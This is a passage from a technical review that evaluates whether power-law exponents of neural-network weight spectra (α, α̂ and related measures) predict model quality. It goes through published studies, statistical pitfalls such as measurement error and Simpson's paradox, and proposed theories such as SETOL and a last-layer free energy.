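It is 1 if there is no error and approaches 0 if the error dominates. Random error adds to the variance of the estimates without adding to their covariance with quality. Dividing that covariance by the larger standard deviation gives

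observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

In an example with invented numbers, each model has 24 layers with exponents around 4, each layer has 60 eigenvalues in its tail, and the true means have a standard deviation of 0.1 between models. The standard error for a single layer is 3/√60 ≈ 0.39, close to the spread between retrained copies of the small networks. A one-layer measure therefore has a reliability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.15) ≈ 0.06. If the errors are independent, averaging 24 layers divides the error variance by 24 and raises the reliability to 0.62. If the exponents and the errors are normally distributed, the one-layer measure would put 42% of pairs of models in the wrong order of true exponent, and the 24-layer average would do so for 21%.

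Averaging over layers doesn't remove a bias that all of a model's layers share, and if that bias differs between models, it distorts their ranking. In the table, this bias has a standard deviation of 0.1 across models and is unrelated to quality, and the true correlation between exponent and quality is −0.8.

| Layers averaged | Reliability, random error only | Observed correlation | Reliability with shared bias | Observed correlation |
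|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| 24 | 0.62 | −0.63 | 0.38 | −0.49 |
| 96 | 0.86 | −0.74 | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.50 | −0.57 |

Random error in the estimated exponents may partly explain their weak correlations with quality in collections of real models, so the true relationship could be stronger than the observed one. Bias that is related to quality, however, can produce a misleading correlation. Larger language models are usually both wider and better, so an exponent that changed with width would correlate with quality even if it contained no information about training.

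### GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large

GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large show how these errors combine. Mason-Williams and colleagues report a mean α of 3.865 ± 0.136 for GPT-2 and 4.013 ± 0.091 for GPT-2 Large, with standard errors of the mean taken across layers. GPT-2 Large is the better model, with a perplexity of 19.4 on a set of Wikipedia articles compared with 29.9 for GPT-2. Under HT-SR, the better model in a family should usually have the lower mean exponent, so ranking these two by α would pick the wrong one.

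The difference in α is 0.148, with a standard error of √(0.136² + 0.091²) ≈ 0.164. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.47, which includes zero, so by this measure the exponents don't distinguish the models.

However, the standard error across layers mostly reflects real differences between layers, such as those between attention matrices and other kinds. Because the analyst has measured every layer, only the error in estimating each layer's exponent makes the model's mean uncertain. If each layer had 60 independent eigenvalues in its tail, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 0.06 and would be about 2.4 standard errors from zero. In that case, GPT-2 Large probably does have the higher mean exponent, and random error is unlikely to explain the wrong ranking.

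Bias is a better explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced individual layers of GPT-2 (width 768) and GPT-2 Large (width 1,280) with random weights and fitted exponents to them. The table gives the mean α of these random layers.

| Randomised matrix | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, input | 16.6 | 22.9 |
| Attention, output | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Feed-forward, first | 18.1 | 24.4 |
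| Feed-forward, second | 18.2 | 26.0 |

The random layers of the larger model have exponents 35% to 42% higher than those of the smaller model, although neither set has been trained. Corresponding matrices have the same proportions in both models, so the increase comes from size rather than aspect ratio. Trained layers may be much less sensitive to size, but a bias only 2% to 3% as large as in the random layers would produce the whole difference of 0.148.

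Fitting α to 768 by 768 windows in both models would make the comparison fairer, because the windows would match in size as well as shape. Windows of this size would slightly weaken the learned directions in GPT-2 Large but not in the square matrices of GPT-2, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with smaller windows. If GPT-2 Large still had the higher mean exponent, width could not explain why α ranks the better model second.

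## Weight-spectrum exponents and test accuracy

One wrongly ranked pair, such as GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, is weak evidence against α as a measure of quality. Several studies compare exponents with test results across dozens or hundreds of models. Their results depend heavily on how the models differed, and the best-known correlations are for a score that combines α with other quantities.

### From a layer to a score

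According to HT-SR, training builds up correlations among a layer's weights, which change the shape of its spectrum. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* lists the theory's six phases as random-like, bleeding-out, bulk+spikes, bulk-decay, heavy-tailed and rank collapse. At first the spectrum looks like that of a random matrix. A few large eigenvalues then separate from the random part, which decays until the whole spectrum is heavy-tailed. In rank collapse, excessive regularisation has destroyed most of the layer's information. The theory predicts that a smaller α, down to about 2, reflects correlations over a wider range of scales and therefore a better model.

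Published ranges for a good α differ. A layer with α = 5 is healthy under the range of 2 to 6 but under-trained under the range of 2 to 4. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* uses the narrower range and treats values far above 6 as possible signs of a poor fit, although the original HT-SR work had found nearly all exponents between 1.5 and 5.

WeightWatcher turns a network into a score as follows:

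1. Take each layer's weight matrix, or each of the several matrices in a convolutional layer.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW.
3. Choose x_min by minimising the KS distance and estimate α by maximum likelihood.
4. Average α over the layers.

The weighted score α̂ ("alpha-hat") multiplies each exponent by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue before averaging over the L layers:

α̂ = (1/L) · Σ α_l log₁₀ λ_max,l.

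Some versions omit the factor 1/L, which makes the score grow with the number of layers.

Unlike α, α̂ depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight multiplies λ_max by four, so if every layer has α = 3, α̂ rises by 3 × 0.60 ≈ 1.8. α̂ also depends on matrix size, because doubling both dimensions of a matrix of random weights with fixed variance doubles λ_max. Common initialisation schemes offset this by using smaller weights in wider layers, but embedding layers, which turn words into vectors, often lack this correction. In GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, λ_max is between about 10 and 100 in most layers but around 100,000 in the first embedding layer. With α = 3, that layer would contribute 15 to the sum, compared with 3 to 6 for an ordinary layer.

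Two networks that compute the same function can also have different values of α̂. Zhang and colleagues multiplied one attention matrix by a constant and divided its partner by the same constant, which leaves the model's output unchanged. With a constant of 10, log₁₀ λ_max rises by 2 in the first matrix and falls by 2 in the second. If their exponents are 4 and 3, which the rescaling doesn't change, the sum in α̂ rises by 2.

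### The 2021 meta-analysis

The main evidence for α̂ comes from *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2021). Martin, Peng and Mahoney collected hundreds of published image and language models and compared measures of their weights with the test accuracies that others had reported. The table gives R² for four series of image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a layer's weights, and the spectral norm measures their largest eigenvalue. For both norms, the table uses the average of the logarithm over layers.

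| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

(The original table gives six VGG models, but the plot lists eight, and the reported rank correlation of 0.93 fits eight models and not six.)

The spectral norm does best in two series and α̂ in the other two. All the measures ranked the five ResNets perfectly, but layer count would have done the same, because each deeper model is more accurate. The 19 models of ResNet-1K are a harder test, and there α̂ has a moderate advantage over both norms.

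None of these results is for α alone. The same study reports that the plain average of α predicts quality less well as depth changes, and uses it mainly to separate well-trained models from poorly trained ones.

A broader comparison covers 108 of the more than 400 models examined, drawn from 17 architectures. It includes only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation between the measure and test error. This rule excludes architectures where the measure falls as test error rises, so the comparison cannot show how often that happens. The average R² values in the published summary exceed 1, which is impossible for this kind of regression.

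GPT and GPT2-small are a clear exception among the language models. They have the same architecture, but OpenAI trained GPT on a deficient data set and later trained GPT2-small on more and better data. A lower α̂ should mean a better model, but α̂ was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. Many of GPT's layers had unusually small largest eigenvalues, which lowered its α̂. The average α ranked the two correctly, with exponents as high as 12 in GPT and none above 6 in GPT2-small. Among the three larger GPT-2 models, however, α̂ fell with size, from 9.74 to 7.67 to 7.17, while the average α was 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81.

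The study therefore recommends α̂ for comparing well-trained models and the average α for detecting poorly trained ones. Choosing between them requires knowing whether a model is well trained, which is difficult without test data. Plotting λ_max for each layer can help, because it may reveal the abnormally small values that made α̂ misleading for GPT.

### The contest models

Entrants in a 2020 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS proposed measures to predict how well networks generalise. Martin and Mahoney reanalysed 96 VGG-like networks from the contest's Task 1, trained on CIFAR-10, and 54 networks from Task 2, trained on photographs of house numbers. The networks in each group had the same depth, but their batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could vary.

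The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and test accuracy. This statistic is the share of model pairs that the two quantities rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. HT-SR predicts a negative τ for α.

| Group | Layers | α | Spectral norm | KS distance | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, 0xx | 4 | −0.55 | 0.41 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Task 1, 1xx | 5 | −0.48 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
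| Task 1, 2xx | 5 | −0.52 | 0.73 | −0.82 | 0.70 |
| Task 1, 5xx | 8 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Task 1, 6xx | 8 | −0.32 | 0.59 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Task 1, 7xx | 9 | −0.51 | 0.61 | −0.58 | −0.06 |
| Task 2, 2xx | 13 | −0.74 | 0.01 | −0.83 | −0.75 |
| Task 2, 6xx | 7 | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| Task 2, 9xx | 10 | −0.87 | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Task 2, 10xx | 10 | −0.67 | 0.60 | −0.67 | −0.38 |

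(The text of the paper mentions four groups in Task 1 and three in Task 2, but the results cover six and four.)

A lower α went with higher accuracy in all ten groups. If α had no relation to accuracy and the groups were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The average R² was 0.55 in Task 1 and 0.58 in Task 2, compared with 0.22 and 0.28 for training accuracy, the obvious baseline when the training data is available. The strength of the correlation ranged from almost nothing in group 5xx to a τ of −0.87 in group 9xx, whose listed settings allow only six models.

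Other measures did as well as α or better in some cases. The spectral norm had a positive τ in every group, and its Task 1 average of 0.61 was larger in magnitude than the −0.41 for α. Learning theory predicts the opposite sign, with smaller norms in better models, but a consistent relationship is useful for prediction in either direction. In Task 2, the KS distance, which measures how far the spectrum is from the fitted power law, had an average R² of 0.71 and was more informative than the exponent.

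These correlations are exploratory, because Martin and Mahoney introduced the average α and the KS distance as quality measures after a preliminary analysis of the same data. The correlations in Task 1 could also partly reflect layer width, since the groups mix convolutional layers 256 and 512 units wide and matrix size affects fitted exponents. Differences in width can't explain the results in Task 2, where all the layers are 512 units wide and the correlations with α are stronger on average.

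### Simpson's paradox

When Martin and Mahoney pooled all the Task 2 networks, the trend reversed and a higher α went with higher accuracy. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. An invented example with three shallow and three deep networks shows how it can happen:

| Depth | α | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
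| Shallow | 3.0 | 90% |
| Shallow | 3.2 | 89% |
| Shallow | 3.4 | 88% |
| Deep | 4.0 | 94% |
| Deep | 4.2 | 93% |
| Deep | 4.4 | 92% |

At either depth, accuracy falls by one point for each 0.2 increase in α, so the correlation is −1. But across all six networks it is +0.76, because the deep networks have both higher exponents and higher accuracy.

A low α is a good sign when choosing a batch size for a 13-layer network, because the relevant trend is among networks of that depth. Among downloaded networks of different depths, the one with the lowest α would be a poor choice.

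Martin and Mahoney argue that α̂ corrects the paradox because the spectral norm captures large changes such as depth, while α captures finer differences in training. In Task 2, the pooled trend for α̂ is in the right direction. But in Task 1, α̂ had an average R² of only 0.09 within groups, so multiplying the two quantities lost most of the information in each. A simpler remedy is to compare networks of equal depth or include depth as a second predictor, since anyone who has the weights can count the layers.

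### Translation models

Yang and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for language. They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the number of training sentences from 160,000 to 2.56 million, along with learning rate, width and depth. They computed 28 measures for each model and compared them with the model's BLEU score, which rates a translation by its overlap with human translations.

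Yang and colleagues divided the measures into shape measures, such as α and the KS distance, and scale measures, such as norms. During training, shape measures tended to follow the test BLEU score, while scale measures followed the generalization gap. The pattern was similar when they varied the learning rate or the amount of data. When the amount of data varied, scale measures performed considerably better if divided by the square root of the number of training examples, but this requires knowing how much data the developer used.

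The most successful measure during training was the rate c in an exponential tail, e^(−cx), which does not involve a power law. The corresponding rate in a truncated power law came second. Yang and colleagues class both rates as shape measures, but they also depend on scale. Doubling every weight, for example, divides c by four. A fall in c during training may therefore reflect growing weights as well as a change in the tail's shape, so the success of c supports α only indirectly.

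Simpson's paradox also appeared when Yang and colleagues added models trained with very high learning rates. The overall trend ran opposite to the trends within groups. They recommend keeping such poorly trained models from biasing the results because they regard HT-SR as a theory of well-trained models. This is reasonable for testing the theory, but it limits α's usefulness as a diagnostic because a user may not know which models to exclude.

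They also examined 51 published language models from families such as BERT and GPT-2. They had no common test score for these models, so they assumed that larger models in a family were better. Under this assumption, any measure that falls as models grow appears to track quality, whatever the reason for the fall. Even so, no measure had a particularly strong rank correlation.

Stable rank tends to rise with layer width, even though a lower value is supposed to indicate a better model. It is the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest one, and it estimates how many directions the layer uses. For a large square layer of untrained, random weights, it is about a quarter of the width, or 128 for a 512-by-512 layer and 256 for a 1,024-by-1,024 layer. Yang and colleagues say this effect of matrix size is why stable rank performed poorly when they varied the width of their translation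 models, and they also treat it as an exception among the published models for this reason.

### Label noise and hyperparameters

The strongest correlation so far comes from a controlled experiment. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained small networks on handwritten digits after replacing between 0% and 100% of the training labels with random ones, with three runs at each of 21 noise levels (63 runs in all). Loftus applied the Hill estimator to the largest tenth of the eigenvalues in one middle layer and used the estimate to predict accuracy on clean test data.

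Loftus checked the predictions by leaving out one noise level at a time, fitting a line to the other 20 and predicting the accuracy at the level left out. A second experiment used clean labels and varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay across 180 settings, again with three runs each. The table gives R² for the held-out predictions. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average accuracy.

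| Measure | 21 noise levels | 180 hyperparameter settings |
|---|---|---|
| α of one layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the same layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Sum of Frobenius norms | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Largest spectral norm | below 0 | 0.103 |

α predicted test accuracy almost perfectly when the labels were noisy, while the norms were almost useless. With clean labels, no measure predicted accuracy well, and two norms did better than α. Loftus found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where accuracies ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%, so it did not arise only because nearly all the digit networks were accurate.

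Loftus's explanation is that random labels have no common structure, so memorising them changes the weights in many directions. In the input layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay above the upper edge for random weights after training on real labels, compared with 76% after training on fully shuffled labels.

The exponents for this layer were 6.5 before training, 2.1 after training on real labels and 3.5 after training on shuffled labels. They probably follow the Pareto convention, since the Marchenko–Pastur distribution predicts about 6.4 for a random layer of this shape under that convention and 7.4 for the density exponent α. If so, α is larger by one, or about 7.5, 3.1 and 4.5. The network trained on shuffled labels classified 9.9% of test digits correctly, no better than guessing, yet its α was far below that of the untrained layer. An exponent below the random baseline is therefore evidence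 that a layer has been trained, but not that the network has learned anything useful.

Loftus chose the measure and layer partly because of earlier results. The first measure tried, based on the spacing between eigenvalues, had failed, and the middle layer had given the best results in an earlier run with six noise levels. Holding out one noise level at a time does not correct for those choices. They are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the Frobenius norm reached only 0.149 even in the layer where it worked best.

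The hyperparameter result may understate how well α predicts test accuracy. The narrowest networks had 64 units per hidden layer, so the top tenth contained only about six eigenvalues, and the standard error from a single run would be about 40% of α − 1. Loftus also pooled networks of different widths and depths, as in the pooled contest data where the trend reversed. Correlations computed separately for each combination of width and depth would show whether α predicts test accuracy better when both are fixed.

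α detected label noise with some success outside the original experiment. Loftus calibrated it on networks trained with artificial label noise, then applied it to CIFAR-10 images labelled by human annotators. The error in the estimated noise was 3% for labels with about 9% noise and 9% for labels with about 40%. Calibration requires training new networks on data with known noise, so a user cannot apply this detector to an arbitrary downloaded model.

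### Privacy leakage

A model that memorises its training data may reveal which records it contained. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* tests whether WeightWatcher's measures can predict this risk. Preen and Smith trained 44 networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a numerical tabular dataset. They varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, then attacked each network with a method that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The table shows rank correlations between the measures and the attack's overall success.

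| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 |

The exponent had almost no correlation with leakage on one data set and a moderate correlation on the other. The correlations were more consistent, at −0.36 and −0.37, for attacks limited to one false alarm per 1,000 records outside the training data. In those attacks, networks with lower exponents, which are better regularised according to HT-SR, tended to leak more.

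Stable rank was the best single predictor of overall attack success, but Preen and Smith say it seems to be mainly a proxy for model capacity. It also correlated positively with test accuracy (0.73 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on Volkert), although HT-SR associates a lower stable rank with better generalization. Larger networks could explain both results. The study does not report the correlation between leakage and the number of parameters, which would test this directly.

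Preen and Smith compared four spectral measures with two definitions of attack success and emphasised the best match for each. They did not test the fitted relationships on new models, so the strongest correlations are probably somewhat overstated.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Zhang and colleagues used exponents to predict the benchmark scores of 499 published language models, with 19 million to 70 billion parameters. They computed a Hill estimate from the top half of each matrix's eigenvalues and combined the estimates into a profile of the model. To predict a model's score, they averaged the scores of the three models with the most similar profiles, giving closer matches more weight.

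They repeated this with 100 random splits into 249 reference models and 250 test models. The average error was 1.95 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the models scored between 23 and 71. A baseline that uses the models' internal activations had an average error of 3.14 points. That baseline was better on two of the other three benchmarks, with average errors of 1.61 points against 2.27 on ARC and 1.96 against 2.99 on TruthfulQA.

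These predictions do not test whether a lower α means a better model. Zhang and colleagues compare profiles by the order of the exponents across layers, so adding 1 to every exponent in a model would not change its profile. The method finds which known models a new one resembles, and it would work even if good models had high exponents.

The resemblance may come largely from shared ancestry. In a separate test, the profiles matched 128 derived models to their original models with 98% accuracy. Fine-tuned versions of one model often have similar benchmark scores, and random splits put these related models in both the reference and the test set. Zhang and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses only model family and parameter count.

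They did check two families separately, using fine-tuned models that scored more than five points above the original. The predicted and true rankings correlated significantly in seven of eight cases, so the profiles probably contain information beyond which family a model belongs to. Holding out entire families would be a harder test, since a model's nearest neighbours could no longer come from its own family.

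### Does α add anything to simpler measures?

Two measures may both correlate with accuracy because they contain the same information. Let r_α and r_n be the correlations of α and a norm with accuracy, and r_αn the correlation between the two measures. A regression that uses both then has

R² = (r_α² + r_n² − 2 r_α r_n r_αn) / (1 − r_αn²).

Martin and Mahoney report the numbers needed to calculate this for the contest networks. In group 6xx of Task 1, the spectral norm alone has an R² of 0.22, and adding α raises it to 0.71. In group 7xx, adding α raises it only from 0.58 to 0.59, because the two measures largely overlap there. Across the ten groups, α raises R² by at least 0.10 in eight and by 0.01 or less in the other two. An irrelevant predictor would typically add less than 0.10 in groups of 12 or more networks. Among networks of equal depth, α therefore seems to contain information that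 the spectral norm lacks. The label-noise experiment, in which α succeeded while the norms failed, provides similar evidence.

The evidence that α tracks test accuracy is much weaker when the models differ in size. Two norms predict better than α in the 180 hyperparameter settings, and the studies of published language models do not separate the effect of the exponent from that of parameter count. Stable rank is a poor substitute for α because it also grows with width. A fair comparison would first predict quality from depth, width and norms, then add α and measure how much the predictions improve on models left out of the fit.

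Simple statistics of the weights can be a much stronger baseline than a single norm. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors trained on such statistics from 120,000 convolutional networks with known test accuracies. The predictors ranked networks with an R² above 0.98, and some could rank networks trained on a data set that was not represented in the predictor's own training data. These predictors must be trained on many networks with known accuracy, whereas HT-SR specifies in advance that lower exponents are better. Where such a collection exists, adding α to the other statistics would show whether the exponent improves the predictions.

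## Theories of why the weight exponent should carry information

The link between α and accuracy depends heavily on the choice of models, so users can't tell from correlations alone when to trust a low exponent. They could tell from a theory that derived the link from premises researchers can check. Three recent attempts at such a theory each have Martin or Mahoney, the founders of HT-SR, among their authors.

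### Where the range from 2 to 6 comes from

HT-SR originally relied on an analogy with matrices whose entries are independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. If the density of the entries falls as w^(−(μ+1)), the eigenvalues of a very large matrix have a power-law tail with α = μ/2 + 1. Values of μ between 2 and 4 should therefore give exponents between 2 and 3. But in *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) show that fits to simulated matrices of realistic size give exponents between 2 and 6, and that these depend strongly on the aspect ratio. For μ above 4 the fitted exponent levels off, so they regard an α above 6 as uninformative.

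The upper limit of 6 thus comes partly from the size and shape of the simulated matrices. The analogy is also incomplete, because the entries of trained layers are not heavy-tailed. Martin and Hinrichs find that these entries almost always fit a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, and they use the simulated matrices only as a guide. A full theory would have to explain how entries without heavy tails produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, and why that spectrum should be related to accuracy.

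### SETOL and the ideal layer

SETOL (semi-empirical theory of learning) addresses the link between the exponent and accuracy. It adapts a model from statistical physics in which a student learns to imitate a teacher, and the overlap between their weights measures how well the student generalises. Martin and Hinrichs use a layer of the trained network as the teacher. They define the layer's quality through its average overlap with all student matrices whose spectra have the same limiting form.

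The derivation has four main premises:

1. Each layer contributes independently to the network's accuracy.
2. The directions that help the network generalise lie in the tail of the spectrum, so the tail alone should reproduce the test error.
3. The tail eigenvalues multiply to 1.
4. The layer is very wide.

These premises imply that the squared quality of a layer equals a sum of 𝒢(λ) over the tail eigenvalues, where 𝒢 depends on the formula the analyst chooses to describe the tail. Martin and Hinrichs recover α and α̂ by using a suitable formula and some approximations motivated by experiments. The exponent therefore enters the theory through the choice of formula, while the more general result depends on all the tail eigenvalues.

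The third premise, the determinant condition, is that the determinant equals 1. A matrix's determinant is the product of its eigenvalues and the factor by which it changes volumes. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1/4 meet the condition because the stretching in one direction exactly offsets the shrinking in another. This condition lets Martin and Hinrichs replace an average over student weights with an average over the matrices that determine their spectra, without a correction factor.

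The determinant condition is independent of α because rescaling the weights changes the determinant but not α. The ten eigenvalues from the earlier example multiply to about 164. Multiplying every weight by 0.775 would bring the product to 1 but leave α at 2.96. When α = 2, the geometric mean of the tail eigenvalues is e ≈ 2.72 times the threshold. The determinant condition requires a geometric mean of 1, so it can hold together with α = 2 only if the tail starts at about 0.37. This prediction is precise if the analyst fixes the scale of the weights in advance.

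Martin and Hinrichs call a layer ideal when it meets the determinant condition and has an α of 2. The value 2 comes from HT-SR and from experience with good models, not independently from the derivation. They argue that 2 is critical because the variance of the eigenvalues is infinite below it. For a power-law density, however, the variance is infinite at any α up to 3, and the mean is also infinite at any α up to 2. A real layer has finitely many eigenvalues, so both are finite in practice.

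They tested the theory on a small three-layer network. They report that the premise about the tail and the determinant condition both hold best when α is at or slightly above 2, and that the determinant condition and α also agree well in large published models. They also overloaded individual layers of the small network. They interpret an α below 2 as a sign that a layer may be slightly overfitted, with worse performance and hysteresis-like effects, in which the layer seems to retain traces of its earlier training. If this is right, a decrease in α indicates better quality only while α stays at or above 2.

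These results support the theory's internal consistency more than its use as a diagnostic. Overloading a layer could lower both α and performance without the lower α causing the drop in performance. Martin and Hinrichs also warn that noise in the labels or data can make α spuriously small. But in Loftus's experiment, shuffling the labels raised a trained layer's α, so the effect of noise on α probably depends on the layer and the training method.

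### Heavy tails without heavy-tailed entries

In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney try to explain where the heavy tails come from. They argue that the popular explanation, that the network inherits a power law from its data, is incomplete, because otherwise different architectures trained on the same data would have similar exponents, and they do not.

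Hodgkinson and colleagues base their own explanation on eigenvalue repulsion. A symmetric two-by-two matrix has equal eigenvalues only if its diagonal entries match and its off-diagonal entry is zero. If the matrix's structure forces the off-diagonal entry to be zero, only the diagonal entries need to match, and the eigenvalues no longer repel each other. Hodgkinson and colleagues propose that training imposes structure on a network's matrices and so weakens the repulsion.

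They represent training as a compromise between reducing the loss and staying close to the initial distribution of parameters. For a matrix with M eigenvalues, they then approximate the effect of structure by including the factor

|λ_i − λ_j|^(κ/M)

in the joint density for every pair of eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix without any special structure has κ = M, and a diagonal matrix has κ = 0. If κ grows without limit as the matrix gets larger, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. If κ stays finite, it approaches a distribution with a heavier tail, the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

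When the mean eigenvalue is 1 and the aspect ratio is Q, the far tail of this distribution for a weight matrix is

p(x) ∝ x^(κ(Q+1)/2 − 1) · e^(−κQx/2).

This is a power of x multiplied by an exponential cutoff. A smaller κ moves the cutoff to larger x and makes the tail heavier. The theory predicts heavy tails in weight spectra, but not power laws. It does predict a true power-law tail for matrices built from a network's features, with α = 1 + κ(Q − 1)/2.

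The power in the weight formula corresponds to a density exponent of 1 − κ(Q+1)/2, which is always below 1, so a fitted α between 2 and 6 can't be an estimate of it. The fitted α mostly reflects the cutoff and therefore depends on the tail window, as it does for a log-normal tail. Yet truncated power laws fitted to real matrices mostly had exponents between 2 and 4. Either real tails differ from the model, or those fits covered a region where the far-tail formula does not apply.

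To test the model, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with six batch sizes and examined a layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 outputs. For batches of 1,000, 800 and 250, most of the spectrum stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. For batches of 100, 50 and 5, they used κ = 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. The network trained with batches of 5 had the heaviest tail but was not the best model. Its layer had lost much of its rank, and they say this over-regularisation impaired its ability to learn.

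The proposed mechanism also conflicts with measurements of the gaps between eigenvalues. With κ = 5.5 and 1,000 eigenvalues, the repulsion exponent κ/M is 0.0055, so neighbouring eigenvalues should be spaced almost like independent points, but Thamm and colleagues found full repulsion in the trained layers they tested. Hodgkinson and colleagues intend the factor as an approximation that spreads the repulsion evenly over all pairs, so it may describe the overall spectrum better than the individual gaps. Even so, full repulsion in trained layers does not support the idea that training weakens repulsion.

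Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest that heavier tails reflect stronger built-in preferences for certain solutions, and that these preferences improve generalization. But they call it "premature" to link κ precisely to generalization, so their model is mainly a theory of the spectrum's shape.

### A free energy from the last layer

Wilson and colleagues try to explain why the exponent should be related to quality. They divide a network into its last layer of weights and the features, which are that layer's inputs. Good features should make the training labels probable for a wide range of last-layer weights. The marginal likelihood measures this by averaging the probability of the labels over all possible last-layer weights. The Bayes free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower values are better.

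Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by assuming a regression problem with squared error and a last layer that fits the training labels exactly, using the smallest possible weights. The last-layer weights W then equal Φ†Y, where Y contains the labels and Φ† is the pseudo-inverse of the feature matrix. Under these assumptions, the part of the free energy that depends on the features splits into a term that depends only on W and a term that depends only on the labels. The label term is the same for every model trained on the same data, so it cancels in comparisons. What remains is

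F = (r/2) · mean(λ) − ½ · mean(ln λ) + ½ ln(2π/r),

where the means run over all the eigenvalues of WᵀW and r is a regularization constant. The first term penalises large weights, and the second penalises eigenvalues close to zero.

To compare finished models, they choose the r that minimises F for each model, which is 1/mean(λ). Apart from a constant, F then becomes

½ ln(arithmetic mean of λ / geometric mean of λ).

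This measure is zero if all the eigenvalues are equal and grows as they spread out. For eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 3, so the value is about 0.26. The calculation doesn't require choosing a tail window or fitting an exponent.

### How well the free energy predicts accuracy

Wilson and colleagues predict a negative correlation between free energy and accuracy. They report a Spearman rank correlation of −0.71 between free energy and ImageNet accuracy for models from torchvision, a public library of image networks. The correlation was also negative in six of the seven architecture families for which they give a value.

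That result excludes vision transformers and models that use dropout just before the last layer, for which the method failed. The table compares the free energy with α and α̂, computed with WeightWatcher. The last row uses the older published weights that Martin, Peng and Mahoney examined. All three measures should correlate negatively with accuracy.

| Image models | Free energy | α | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
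| Torchvision, without the two excluded types | −0.71 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Older DenseNet, ResNet and VGG weights | 0.48 | 0.54 | −0.87 |

In three of the four groups, models with a higher α tended to be more accurate, contrary to HT-SR's prediction. The groups pool different architectures, so Simpson's paradox may partly explain this, but a user choosing among downloaded models faces the same problem. The free energy did better in the main group and worse than α̂ in two others. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout keeps complex correlations from forming in the last layer, and that dividing a vision transformer into features and a last layer may be too crude. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the method had failed.

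Language models provide much less evidence. For six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was −0.66. For six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, the correlation with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.77.

Six models can be ordered in 720 ways. If there are no ties and every order is equally likely, 126 of them give a correlation at least as strong as −0.66 in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.175. For −0.77, the count is 74 and the p-value is 0.103. With six models, a correlation must be at least 0.886 in magnitude to reach the 5% level. Counting only the predicted direction halves the p-values to 0.088 and 0.051, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

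Model size is also a problem, as in the earlier studies of language models, because the models in each family differ mainly in size. Wilson and colleagues had to use a second version of the formula because these models have more possible output tokens than features. They acknowledge that this version does not immediately allow comparisons between models of different widths. The derivation also assumes that a model fits its training data exactly, and they note that large language models often do not.

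### The optimal heaviness

The theory also predicts how the spectrum should change during training. Wilson and colleagues assume that the spectrum follows the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution, but let the rate β of the exponential cutoff vary separately from κ. They call h = κ/β the heaviness and prove that, for a fixed κ, the free energy has a single minimum at an optimal h.

In this model, the mean eigenvalue is Qh/2, apart from an offset equal to the smallest eigenvalue. For a matrix of a given shape, h is therefore essentially a measure of the average size of the eigenvalues. The relative spread depends on κ, because the mean square of the eigenvalues divided by their squared mean is

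1 + 1/Q + 2/(κQ).

At a fixed mean, increasing κ makes the spectrum less spread out, just as it made the tail lighter in the earlier model. If β is fixed instead, increasing κ makes the tail heavier but also raises the mean.

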